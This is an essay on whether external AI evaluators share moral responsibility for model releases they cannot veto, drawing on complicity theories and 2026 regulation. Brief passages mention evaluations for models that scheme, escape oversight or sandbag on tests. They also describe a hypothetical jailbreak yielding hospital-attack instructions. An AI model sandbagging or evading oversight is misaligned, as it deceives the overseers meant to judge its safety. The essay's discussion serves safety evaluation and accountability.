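# The moral responsibility of external AI evaluators for releases they cannot veto

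## Who tests AI models before release, and who decides

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, often let outside organisations test those models before release. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at planning a biological attack, and for ways around the safeguards that should keep those abilities out of users' hands. Outside organisations that test models or review a developer's own safety claims are called external evaluators. The developer decides on deployment, which means releasing the model to the public or running it inside the company. External evaluators can tell the developer what they found and what they think it should do, but they cannot veto a deployment.

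Suppose an evaluator gets two weeks with an unreleased model and finds that a patient user can get around its safeguards through conversation and obtain working instructions for attacking a hospital's computers. The evaluator reports this and recommends a delay. The developer thinks the risk is smaller, blocks only the method described in the report and releases the model the following week. Its system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, mentions that outside experts tested it. Some months later, an attacker finds a similar method and uses it. The developer decided to release the model, but the evaluator knew about the weakness, and the mention of outside testing may have helped persuade customers that the model was safe. What responsibility, if any, does the evaluator bear?

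The case is invented, but its division of labour is standard. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, the decision usually has two stages. The developer's own staff first test whether a model crosses a threshold for severe harm, for instance by giving substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test those, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute to either stage, but the Forum says their work complements the developer's internal process rather than replacing it.

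### The organisations that test

Some evaluators grew out of research on AI risk. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It relies on donations and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research does related work on models that deceive the people overseeing them. Other evaluators are businesses, such as Irregular, a security company that tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. Governments also have testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit these two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which suggests that testing can be useful even without a veto.

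The field of external AI evaluation is small. METR lists 27 technical staff, and the Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. A December 2025 survey of the field by Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary, that a handful of developers accounted for most of it, and that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. New York State is setting up a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced models independently and draw on more than 80 researchers, according to a Chinese-language news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

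External evaluators are scarce, which gives each one some leverage, since a developer that loses one has few others to turn to. Developers have leverage too, because only a few companies build frontier models, and an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a good part of what it could study.

### What outside testers do

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is the fullest public description a developer has given of external testing. It divides the work into independent evaluation, methodology review and probing by subject-matter experts.

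In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about some ability of the model. For GPT-5, outside teams examined how well the model worked on long tasks without help, whether it schemed or tried to escape oversight, and how well it planned laboratory work and attacked computer systems. Teams testing cyber and biological abilities worked with versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This access matters because a model may sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, and its answers alone may not reveal this.

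Some outside experts review a developer's test methods instead of running tests themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, its staff retrained the model to be as harmful as they could manage in biology and cyberattack, to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it. They then asked outsiders to check the method rather than repeat the experiment, because, they said, few organisations beyond the major labs have the equipment or expertise to do so. Over several weeks the reviewers studied records of the tests and sent back recommendations. OpenAI adopted some, explained why it rejected others, and released the model. This is a mild example of outsiders advising while the developer decides, since the recommendations concerned how to test and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a reviewer asked it to hold the model back.

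Expert probing relies more on the outsider's knowledge than on their methods. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The specialists worked from start to finish through biological scenarios they had devised, then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

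People in these roles know very different things about a model, so it would be odd to hold them all equally responsible. An independent evaluator has watched the model succeed or fail. A methodology reviewer may never have run it, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that such a review cannot catch mistakes in how staff carried out the tests. A specialist on a panel knows how a few scenarios went but may know little about the rest of the evidence. Even the independent evaluator's knowledge becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess the risk, so the model in public use may differ from the one the evaluator tested.

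### Evaluators, auditors, certifiers and regulators

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, which does harm because each word suggests a different amount of power. Brundage and colleagues distinguish them as follows. Evaluation measures or describes something about a model or the company that runs it. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party, meant to give other people assurance, which is the degree of confidence that the work's access, scope and methods can justify. They hold that frontier AI auditing in their full sense, with deep access to a company's private information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

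| Role | Typical work | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Tests a model, or reviews the developer's tests | Can report a finding and recommend a response |
| Auditor | Checks a company's claims and practices against a standard | Can give an unfavourable opinion or decline to give one |
| Certifier | Grants a mark to products that meet a standard | Can withhold the mark, which hurts if buyers insist on it |
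| Regulator | Enforces legal duties | Can fine the developer and, under some laws, keep a product off the market |

Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety organisation, to test their goods because buyers avoid products without a mark they trust. A certifier's power comes from customers, while a regulator's comes from law. The strongest form of regulatory power is pre-market approval of medicines. American law has barred companies from selling a drug without this approval since a poisonous preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. In December 2026, the United States had no general requirement of this kind for frontier AI models.

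### What an evaluator can do without a veto

An evaluator can inform the developer, advise it, publish its findings, refuse to let the developer cite its work, and withdraw. Informing and advising work only if the developer is willing to listen. This limits the evaluator's influence, but not severely, because a developer usually has its own reasons to want to hear about a dangerous flaw before its customers do.

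Publishing test results informs people outside the developer, including users, journalists, competitors and governments. Developers control publication more tightly than any other power evaluators have. OpenAI, for example, requires evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything from a pre-release test.

An evaluator that thinks a release is unsafe might reasonably refuse to be named in the system card, so that nobody takes its involvement for approval. This may not work, because system cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, and a reader may find anonymous "external experts" reassuring enough. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will also soon require large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved whenever they deploy a new frontier model. An evaluator might keep its name out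 of that summary, but the developer will still have to disclose that outsiders took part.

An external evaluator that stops working with a developer deprives it of future help, and perhaps of some credibility if people hear about the withdrawal. If nobody hears about it, the developer has one fewer critic and the public learns nothing.

### Who could lawfully stop a release in December 2026

The developer could keep a model off the market at any time and for any reason. Apart from the courts, two public authorities in the United States and the European Union also had the means to do so, the US Department of Commerce and the European Commission.

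Outside testing is already close to a duty in the European Union. Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions, such as when a developer searches properly and finds nobody qualified. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Brundage and colleagues judge that the Code deals fully with misuse and with unintended behaviour by AI systems, which the California and New York laws cover only in part. The evaluator has no power to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer makes that judgment, and the Commission has the power to overrule it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and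 fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up what Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a voluntary government review of new frontier models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the government may see a model up to 30 days before release and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. The federal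 government can therefore stop a model, including one already in use, and it has done so under a law unrelated to safety testing. A private evaluator could at most have supplied evidence for that decision.

California, New York and Illinois have instead built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it. Latham & Watkins point out that developers describe this commitment themselves and that the law does not require them to undergo an audit.

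New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its one outright bar forbids large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. A bad result from an outside test cannot, on its own, make a deployment unlawful there. It may not count as a reportable incident either. The act's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour.

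An evaluator could gain something like a veto indirectly if a developer wrote into its own framework a promise not to deploy over the evaluator's objection. The promise would have some legal force in New York, where the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its framework, up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. These sums are small for companies with revenues above $500 million. Developers have shown no eagerness to make such promises. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, 張 reports, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not commit to automatically blocking a model that had not passed independent safety tests.

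Illinois went furthest, with a law signed in July 2026 that is the first in the country to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins expect qualified firms to be scarce, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers often lack experience of formal audits. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor describes whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and may recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit is annual and covers whether the company followed the required process, so a model could be in use for months before the auditor looked at how the company came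 to release it. The audit provisions give the auditor no power to delay a deployment.

No private evaluator held a legal veto in any of these places at the end of 2026, and the Illinois audits will not create one. However, a clause in the RAISE Act preserves a large developer's freedom to argue that some other person or entity "may be responsible" for a catastrophe involving its model, and it neither mentions nor excludes evaluators.

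## When someone who cannot stop a decision shares the blame for it

After a harmful release, an external evaluator might be held responsible for the deployment, for its own report, or for what other people did in reliance on its work. Arguments about evaluators often fail to distinguish these. The developer decides whether to deploy, while the evaluator decides what its report says and leaves out. Reliance is an intermediate case, because an evaluator can usually guess what a hospital's purchasing manager will conclude from the words "tested by outside experts" but cannot control it.

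An evaluator can do well on one of these and badly on another. It may write an honest and careful report and still contribute to a reckless release. Or it may carelessly praise a model that happens to harm nobody, in which case it is responsible for a bad report but not for a harmful deployment.

### The argument from the missing veto

Moral philosophers usually blame people for an action only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail is to blame for the crash if he ignored a month of grinding noises, but not if the brakes failed without warning. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) limit "should have known" to facts that a person could have discovered and that were worth the time and effort of discovering. So an evaluator with two weeks of access is not to blame for missing a flaw that takes two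 months to find, but it may well be to blame for missing one in test records that the developer sent and it never opened.

Evaluators cannot often plead ignorance, since finding things out is their job. They might plead a lack of control:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they could control whether it happened.
2. An evaluator without a veto cannot control whether the developer releases a model.
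3. So an evaluator without a veto is not to blame for the release.

Even if this argument works, it applies only to the deployment. The evaluator controlled its own report and could have written a different one whatever the developer planned to do.

The first premise is also open to doubt. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk by the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, describes two assumptions that most people grow up with: that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and only if I could control whether it happened. But groups can do very serious harm even when each member can truthfully say that they made no difference and couldn't control it.

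### Jones, Black and the excuse of inevitability

The premise resembles a much older idea, that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*). Philosophers more or less took this for granted until Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that it was false.

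Frankfurt imagines a man called Jones who decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear, he is not responsible for the act, though he may still be responsible for the earlier decision. But Jones might instead act on his earlier decision, even though the threat alone would have made him do the same thing. Frankfurt sees no reason to excuse him in that case, because the threat played no part in what he did.

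Frankfurt adds a second man, Black, to answer the objection that Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Black wants Jones to do a particular thing and can tell from a twitch in his face what he is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will step in with a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt concludes that an inability to do otherwise excuses people only if they acted solely because of it.

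Philosophers still dispute the example. David Widerker and Robert Kane argued that cases like it are fundamentally flawed, and *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offered a new one meant to avoid their objections. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) drew from Frankfurt the broad lesson that responsibility need not require control, and argued that even people who think determinism would rule out responsibility can accept this.

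Frankfurt's cases are useful for testing an evaluator's excuses, but they do not show that the evaluator is responsible for a deployment, because Jones does the deed himself, whereas an evaluator writes a report and another organisation releases the model. Suppose an evaluator praises a model that it has doubts about, and later explains that the developer would have released it anyway. Even if this is true, it does not excuse the evaluator if it wrote the praise to win next year's contract, because the inevitability of the release played no part in its decision to praise the model.

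### When one person's choice changes nothing

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when each of several causes was enough to produce it. Lepora and Goodin describe a firing squad in which four bullets reach the victim's heart at the same moment. If any one marksman had refused to fire, the victim would still have died. If people were responsible only for outcomes that their own choice would have changed, nobody would be responsible for this death, and a murderer could escape blame by recruiting others to kill the victim at the same time.

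Lepora and Goodin call an act "potentially essential" if it would have decided the outcome in some realistic scenario, such as one where the other three rifles jammed. A back-up assassin's role is potentially essential even if the first shot kills. They judge acts by what people could reasonably expect at the time, because people need moral guidance before they know how things will turn out.

An evaluator rarely knows in advance that its opinion will make no difference. The executives may disagree, and a worried employee may want an outside opinion to take into the meeting. An evaluator that later says "they had already made up their minds" may be relying on something it did not know when it wrote its report.

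Still, some chances of making a difference are too small to matter much. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith considers people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. If a shop reorders only after every hundredth or thousandth sale, most purchases trigger nothing, and Lawford-Smith allows that it may be permissible to take a small enough risk of causing an injustice. Evaluators can rely on this point less than shoppers can, because a developer may consult only a few outside organisations about a model. Each then has a much better chance of changing the decision than one shopper has of triggering an order.

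### Many hands

Researchers, safety staff, lawyers, product managers and executives all contribute to a release, and several external evaluators may too. When so many people contribute to a decision in so many ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, which discussed decisions made in government.

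Thompson thinks that the two usual responses distort responsibility. Hierarchical responsibility places it on whoever is at the top. In a model release, the chief executive would answer for everything and the evaluator for nothing, even if the evaluator lied. Collective responsibility spreads the blame over everyone involved, so an evaluator that pleaded for a delay is blamed as much as the executive who refused it.

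Thompson prefers to judge people individually, by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly. An evaluator might deny helping to cause the outcome because nobody at the developer read its report. Or it might deny acting willingly because the developer had promised to fix the flaw before releasing the model, so it didn't know the flaw would remain. People can check both claims against emails and dates, which makes them much easier to settle than the question of who was "really" in charge.

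The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more pessimistic idea, the "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009) reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that it is too quick to conclude from such cases that individual responsibility falls short. External evaluators give little reason for this pessimism anyway, because an evaluator has its own staff and report, and outsiders can trace its part in a release more easily than a middle manager's.

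### Three accounts of complicity

Thompson's criteria help separate the contributors, but an evaluator also needs to know how much involvement makes it complicit, meaning that it shares responsibility for the developer's wrong. On every theory of complicity, someone else must have done something wrong. A developer might weigh the evidence fairly, release a model with a small known risk and be unlucky. If the release was not wrong, the evaluator is not complicit in it, however bad the damage.

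#### Kutz: joining in

Under the Complicity Principle from Kutz's *Complicity* (2000), which Lawford-Smith quotes, I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally take part in their wrong, regardless of how much difference I make. Taking part requires a "participatory intention": I must intend my act to contribute to a collective end. Kutz's central example is the Allied bombing of Dresden. Hundreds of planes took part, so one crew more or less would have changed little, but the airmen who felt accountable were thinking of what they had done together.

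Lawford-Smith objects that Kutz's principle makes people accountable for too much. She imagines Manu, who clears picnickers from a park so that his workmates can play rugby there. If he shouts at the picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad, the principle seems to make the players accountable for his behaviour, because he was serving their shared goal. Similarly, if all the evaluators of a model share one project with the developer, a scrupulous evaluator could be accountable for a dishonest one's report, which seems absurd.

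In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) applies his view to people whose work is closer to an evaluator's. After the September 2001 attacks, lawyers in the US government wrote memos arguing that the laws against torture and prisoner abuse did not apply to many detainees. Most of these lawyers did not make the policy, and Kutz accepts that many of the abuses would probably have happened without them. He still holds them complicit because they gave the policy legal and political cover that could have made a difference, when they could at least have said "wait a minute".

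The comparison with evaluators is good but imperfect, because the Justice Department lawyers' opinions bound other agencies, which gave them more power than any evaluator has. The lawyers also argued one-sidedly for what their client wanted. Lawyers in the military and the State Department objected strongly, and Kutz does not accuse them of complicity for giving advice. So his case against the Justice Department lawyers applies most strongly to an evaluator that approves a release, and much less to one that warns against it.

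#### Gardner: causing harm through someone else

Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that an accomplice must causally contribute to a wrong through the principal, the person who commits it. Gardner does not require the contribution to be necessary. If I lend a burglar tools and the burglar uses them, I am an accomplice even if the burglar would have got in without them. But if my attempt to help has no effect on the burglary, I am not an accomplice, though I may have done wrong by trying.

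Kutz disagrees. He imagines someone giving murderers a spare rifle in case theirs jam. Their rifles work, so the spare makes no difference to the killing, but Kutz still counts the supplier as an accomplice because the help could have mattered. Suppose a developer obtains an evaluator's endorsement, files it unread and releases the model. Kutz could call the evaluator complicit in the release if it meant to help, whereas on Gardner's view it tried to help and failed.

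Gardner also points out that a person can commit some wrongs only directly. If I pay a hitman, I am an accomplice to a killing, but the hitman is the killer. Gardner counts deceit among these wrongs. An evaluator that publishes something it knows to be misleading is therefore a principal in deceiving its readers, even though it is at most an accomplice to the release. If the developer quotes an honest report so selectively that readers misunderstand it, the developer is the deceiver.

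#### Lepora and Goodin: contributing knowingly

Lepora and Goodin require less for complicity than Kutz does. They argue that anyone who voluntarily contributes to another person's wrong is complicit if they know, or culpably fail to know, both that their act contributes and that the other person's conduct is wrong. The contributor need not join in the wrong or want it to succeed. Lepora and Goodin accuse Kutz of confusing contributing with participating. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop.

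Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, add that a potential causal contribution is enough for complicity, but that wilfully overlooking a wrong can fall short of it if doing so contributes nothing. Someone who meets this minimum has "a case to answer", but may have a perfectly good answer.

They then grade complicity by the badness of the principal wrong, the helper's responsibility for the contributory act, the extent of the contribution and the extent to which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility here depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and on what the helper knew. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula:

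blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes a lot to the robbery but has no responsibility for that contribution, so the teller's blame is zero. Someone who does not share the robbers' purpose can still be to blame, because the first part of the formula does not depend on purpose. Nobody could measure most of these factors exactly, but the formula shows which excuses remove all the blame and which remove only some.

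The extent of the contribution depends on several factors, listed below with their meanings from the book. The last column applies them to an evaluator.

| Factor | What Lepora and Goodin mean by it | What to ask about an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Essentiality | Whether the wrong needs this act in every possible way it could happen, or only in some | Could the developer have released the model without the evaluation? |
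| Centrality | The share of possible ways, weighted by probability, in which the wrong needs the act | How likely was the report to be what made the release possible? |
| Proximity | How few choices and chance events come between the act and the wrong | How many decisions did the developer still have to make? |
| Irreversibility | Whether the act locks in later steps | Could the evaluator still correct or withdraw its opinion? |
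| Temporality | Whether the act comes before or after the wrong; later acts can help to sustain a wrongful practice | Did the evaluator defend the release afterwards? |
| Planning role | Whether the person made the plan or merely followed it | Did the evaluator help to design the release? |
| Responsiveness | Whether the person adjusts to what others do in order to make the plan work | Did it change its report to fit the developer's timetable? |

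Centrality is the only one of these that comes with a calculation. Suppose that releasing a model would be wrong, and that there is a 60% chance that the executives release it regardless of what outsiders think, a 20% chance that a divided board releases it only because an evaluator endorsed it, and a 20% chance that it is not released. The total chance of release is 80%, and the endorsement is necessary for 20 of those 80 percentage points. Its centrality is therefore one quarter, which is well above zero even though the evaluator does not control the decision.

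### An evaluator that objects and helps anyway

The hardest case for these theories is an evaluator that opposes a release but makes it easier. The evaluator in the hospital example recommended a delay, but it also described the flaw clearly enough for the developer to block that one method and go ahead. Its work made the model somewhat safer and removed an obstacle to releasing it.

For Kutz, a lot depends on how one describes the shared project. If the project was to find out whether the model was safe, the evaluator joined it willingly, but the project was not wrong. If the project was to get the model released, the evaluator never intended to contribute to it. Either way, the evaluator seems to escape complicity. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) widens Kutz's principle to cover people who participate knowingly, which could make the evaluator complicit if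 it knew that the developer would use its work to push a wrongful release through.

Gardner would ask whether the evaluator in fact assisted the wrongful release, and then let the evaluator justify doing so. If it helped in order to make the release less dangerous, and was right to think it would, its help may have been justified. Gardner thinks people should settle at least some questions of justification before they call anyone an accomplice, so on this view the evaluator may not be complicit at all.

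On Lepora and Goodin's account, the evaluator is probably complicit, since it voluntarily contributed to something it believed was wrong. But it does not share the developer's purpose, and helping may have been right on balance. They apply the same reasoning to humanitarian organisations whose aid could contribute to wrongdoing in Rwandan refugee camps. They argue that complicity is sometimes the right choice, and that a person who makes it should acknowledge the wrong they contributed to.

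In practice, Gardner's account is closer to Lepora and Goodin's than it sounds. On both accounts, it matters why the evaluator helped and whether the help did enough good. Lepora and Goodin's seems to fit evaluators better, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether an outside organisation has "joined" a release. But calling a justified contributor "complicit" can make it sound guilty. An evaluator that reports a flaw so that the developer can fix it has usually done what it should, even if the developer then releases the model too soon.

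### "Someone worse would do the job"

An evaluator might defend its part in a release by saying that a less careful organisation would otherwise have taken its place. The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case that tests this defence in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist, needs work to support his family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

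A consequentialist judges acts by their results and, on the facts as Williams gives them, will probably tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons research will go more slowly. Williams objected that this view makes George responsible for what the other chemist would do in much the same way as for what he does himself, and requires him to set aside a commitment he has built his life around. Williams described this as a threat to George's integrity.

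Consequentialists have a reasonable reply. George may care deeply about keeping out of weapons research, but on the utilitarian view described in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), he should also ask whether his commitments are worth having. If more people will die because George refused to take part, keeping his conscience clean seems hard to justify. Gardner describes a related charge, that people who care more about their own wrongs than about other people's are squeamish or self-indulgent.

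Gardner has some sympathy with this charge but still thinks that most people who use the replacement defence are not entitled to it. An arms dealer who says, "If I don't do it, somebody else will," may be right, but other people's arms deals can justify the dealer's own only if the dealer traded in order to prevent them. A dealer who traded for the money cannot claim that justification afterwards.

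An evaluator can therefore use this defence only if it took part to prevent a worse evaluator from taking its place, and if a replacement was likely to exist and likely to do worse work. The shortage of capable evaluators can strengthen or weaken the defence. A developer that loses a good evaluator may well have to settle for a poor one, which supports the defence, or it may find nobody and have to say so, which undermines it.

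The evaluator must also behave better than its replacement would have. George does some good only if he works more slowly than the zealous chemist would. If he works just as hard, he prevents no harm. Likewise, an evaluator that replaces a lax competitor prevents nothing if it then writes a lax report. The defence does not justify misrepresenting the results, even when it justifies doing the tests.

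The comparison with George is unfair to evaluators in one respect, because George objects to the work itself, whereas an evaluator usually believes in testing and objects only to what the developer may do with the results. Williams's worry about integrity is therefore weaker when an evaluator agrees to run tests, and much stronger when the developer asks it to endorse a model it distrusts. Taking part can still contribute to safety-washing, in which outside testing makes a product look safer than the evidence supports, but the evaluator should weigh that risk against the good the tests might do.

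### Four evaluators and one release

Suppose four organisations tested the earlier model, which a persistent user could talk into helping with an attack on a hospital. Each found the weakness and told the developer. The developer blocked the exact method they described but, to get ahead of a competitor, released the model without checking for similar ones. The developer's staff had good reason to expect similar methods to work, so the release was wrong. The system card mentioned outside testing. An attacker then used a similar method to disable the computers of a hospital that had bought the model for its staff.

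The four evaluators behaved differently:

- The silent evaluator had signed a confidentiality agreement. It described the weakness to the developer, recommended nothing and never spoke publicly.
- The publishing evaluator released a short, accurate report. It explained that two weeks of testing had found one weakness, that the developer had blocked it, and that nobody had checked for similar ones.
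- The advising evaluator privately told the developer not to release the model and explained why blocking one method was not enough.
- The endorsing evaluator doubted that the safeguards would hold, but let the developer quote it as calling them "robust".

The theories give these answers about who shares responsibility for the release:

| Evaluator | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
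| Silent | Only if it meant its work to help the release along | Perhaps, if it could have helped to prevent the release and had no good reason for silence | Probably, if it knew the release was wrong and the developer was counting on its testing or silence |
| Publishing | No, if its aim was to inform people | Probably not; any help to the developer seems easy to justify | Perhaps slightly, with a good answer |
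| Advising | No, since it opposed the release | Probably not, if it gave its help to reduce the danger | Perhaps slightly, with a good answer |
| Endorsing | Yes, if it meant to support the release, even if the developer did not need it | Yes, if the endorsement did help | Yes, and the most to blame of the four |

The silent evaluator is the hardest of the four to judge. Gardner thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, but that people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. How well placed this evaluator was depends on whether a public warning would have worked and whether the warning might have given attackers instructions they could use. Lepora and Goodin would call the evaluator conniving if it merely ignored the wrong, and complicit if the developer went ahead because it expected nobody to object.

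The evaluator's confidentiality agreement is a better excuse if it was the only reason the evaluator kept quiet. If the evaluator would have stayed silent anyway to please the developer, it loses that excuse under Frankfurt's test. Even if the agreement does explain the silence, the evaluator chose to sign it. Like the Jones who acted from panic, the evaluator can be responsible for that earlier decision even if it has an excuse for its later silence. The agreement also did not stop the evaluator from telling the developer to delay, and nothing in the case explains why it didn't.

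The publishing evaluator bears little blame for its report. It could have foreseen that some customers would notice only that outsiders had tested the model, so it had reason to state the limits of its work where people would see them. If it did and the hospital ignored them, the evaluator is hardly to blame for the hospital's mistake. It bears more blame if it put the limits in an appendix and gave the report an optimistic title.

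The advising evaluator served the developer well by giving it a clear warning, which the developer ignored, but the hospital never received a warning. The developer could also cite the evaluator's tests while leaving out its advice, so tests that gave the developer a reason to stop may have reassured customers. A private warning does not settle whether the evaluator should then have resigned or gone public.

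The endorsing evaluator misled the hospital directly. If the developer would have released the model even without the quotation, that might reduce the evaluator's share of the blame for the release, but it does not excuse the deception. The evaluator had a good deal of influence over this customer, even though it had no control over the release. If the hospital had known about the evaluator's doubts, it could have refused to buy the model or limited what staff could do with it.

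In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of a person's blame (which of the group's actions they are to blame for) from its degree. Shared intentions, mutual influence and common knowledge widen the scope. The endorsing evaluator and the developer both knew what the quotation was for and wanted readers to believe it, so each bears some blame for what the other did with it. The advising evaluator had hardly any such connection with the endorsing evaluator, even though both tested the same model.

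Collins and de Haan think that luck affects blame in group harms, although people mostly control how much blame they bear. Lepora and Goodin leave less room for luck, because they judge an act by what the person doing it could have expected. On their view, the endorsing evaluator would be just as much to blame if no attacker had found the weakness. This seems right for the evaluator's report. People would be much angrier after the hospital attack, but the evaluator wrote the same words with the same doubts in both cases.

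### Duties to explain and repair

An evaluator can owe people an explanation or a correction without being to blame. In Gardner's terms, being responsible for an action means owing a justification or an excuse for it, and a person who has a good one still has to give it. The publishing evaluator, for example, should be ready to explain to the hospital what it tested and why it tested no further. If it learns that people are misreading its report, it should correct them, even if it wrote the report carefully.

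Repairing a wrong takes more than explaining it. Kelly (2011) argues in *Reparative Justice* that people who participate in an injustice may be obliged to repair it, and that what they owe depends on the kind of injustice and each person's relation to it. The endorsing evaluator should withdraw its endorsement, admit its doubts and tell other customers about them. It could also retest the model at its own expense. The silent evaluator might owe the hospital's investigators whatever it can lawfully tell them about the weakness.

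It is less clear who should bear the costs. In *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, Jubb discusses the claim that people who contribute to a collective harm should cover its costs between them, at least if the harm would otherwise violate somebody's rights, and doubts that it holds in general. There are good reasons to doubt it in the evaluators' case, because an equal split would make an evaluator pay as much as the developer that ignored its advice, and would discourage careful organisations from testing dangerous models at all. What the law would make each of them pay is a separate matter.

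The advising evaluator probably has nothing to repair, but the hospital and the public may believe that nobody saw the danger coming. Unless a binding promise or a danger to others prevents it, the evaluator should tell them that it warned the developer and that the developer released the model anyway.

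## Deciding whether to take part: useful scrutiny or false legitimacy

All four evaluators in the hospital case had agreed to test the model. An organisation that declined would have avoided the risk of withholding a finding or giving an endorsement it later regretted, but it would not have found the weakness either. Evaluators have to decide whether to take part before they know what their tests will show or what the developer will do with the results. Taking part makes sense if the work is likely to do more good by exposing faults than harm by making the developer look careful.

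### From greenwashing to safety-washing

In the 1960s, hotels asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, which also cut laundry bills. Jay Westerveld, who coined "greenwashing", concluded that such gestures were often really aimed at profit. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post from early 2023, retells this story and compares it with "humanewashing", such as putting pictures of rustic farms on eggs from industrial farms. It also quotes an article about a survey in which claims about animal welfare and natural production made more than half of consumers keener to buy.

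The towel notices presumably saved some water, and they misled guests only if the guests concluded that the hotel cared about the environment in general. Outside testing of an AI model can likewise be both useful and misleading. The test may find real faults, but mentioning it can lead customers to think too highly of the developer.

Critics of AI companies adapted the word to "ethics-washing", meaning paying lip service to ethical principles. A note to the same post lists varieties such as "ethics theatre" (making a big show of one's ethics work) and "ethics shopping" (picking the guidelines that are easiest to adopt). A developer could also shop for evaluators and hire the one whose tests its model was most likely to pass.

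*AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) extended the idea of greenwashing to audits. Governments were then adopting or considering compulsory audits of automated decision systems to make companies and public agencies accountable for the harm those systems caused. A company audit-washes when it gets credit for an audit without becoming any more accountable. It needs an outsider's help to do this, whereas a hotel can greenwash on its own, so the accusation applies partly to the auditor.

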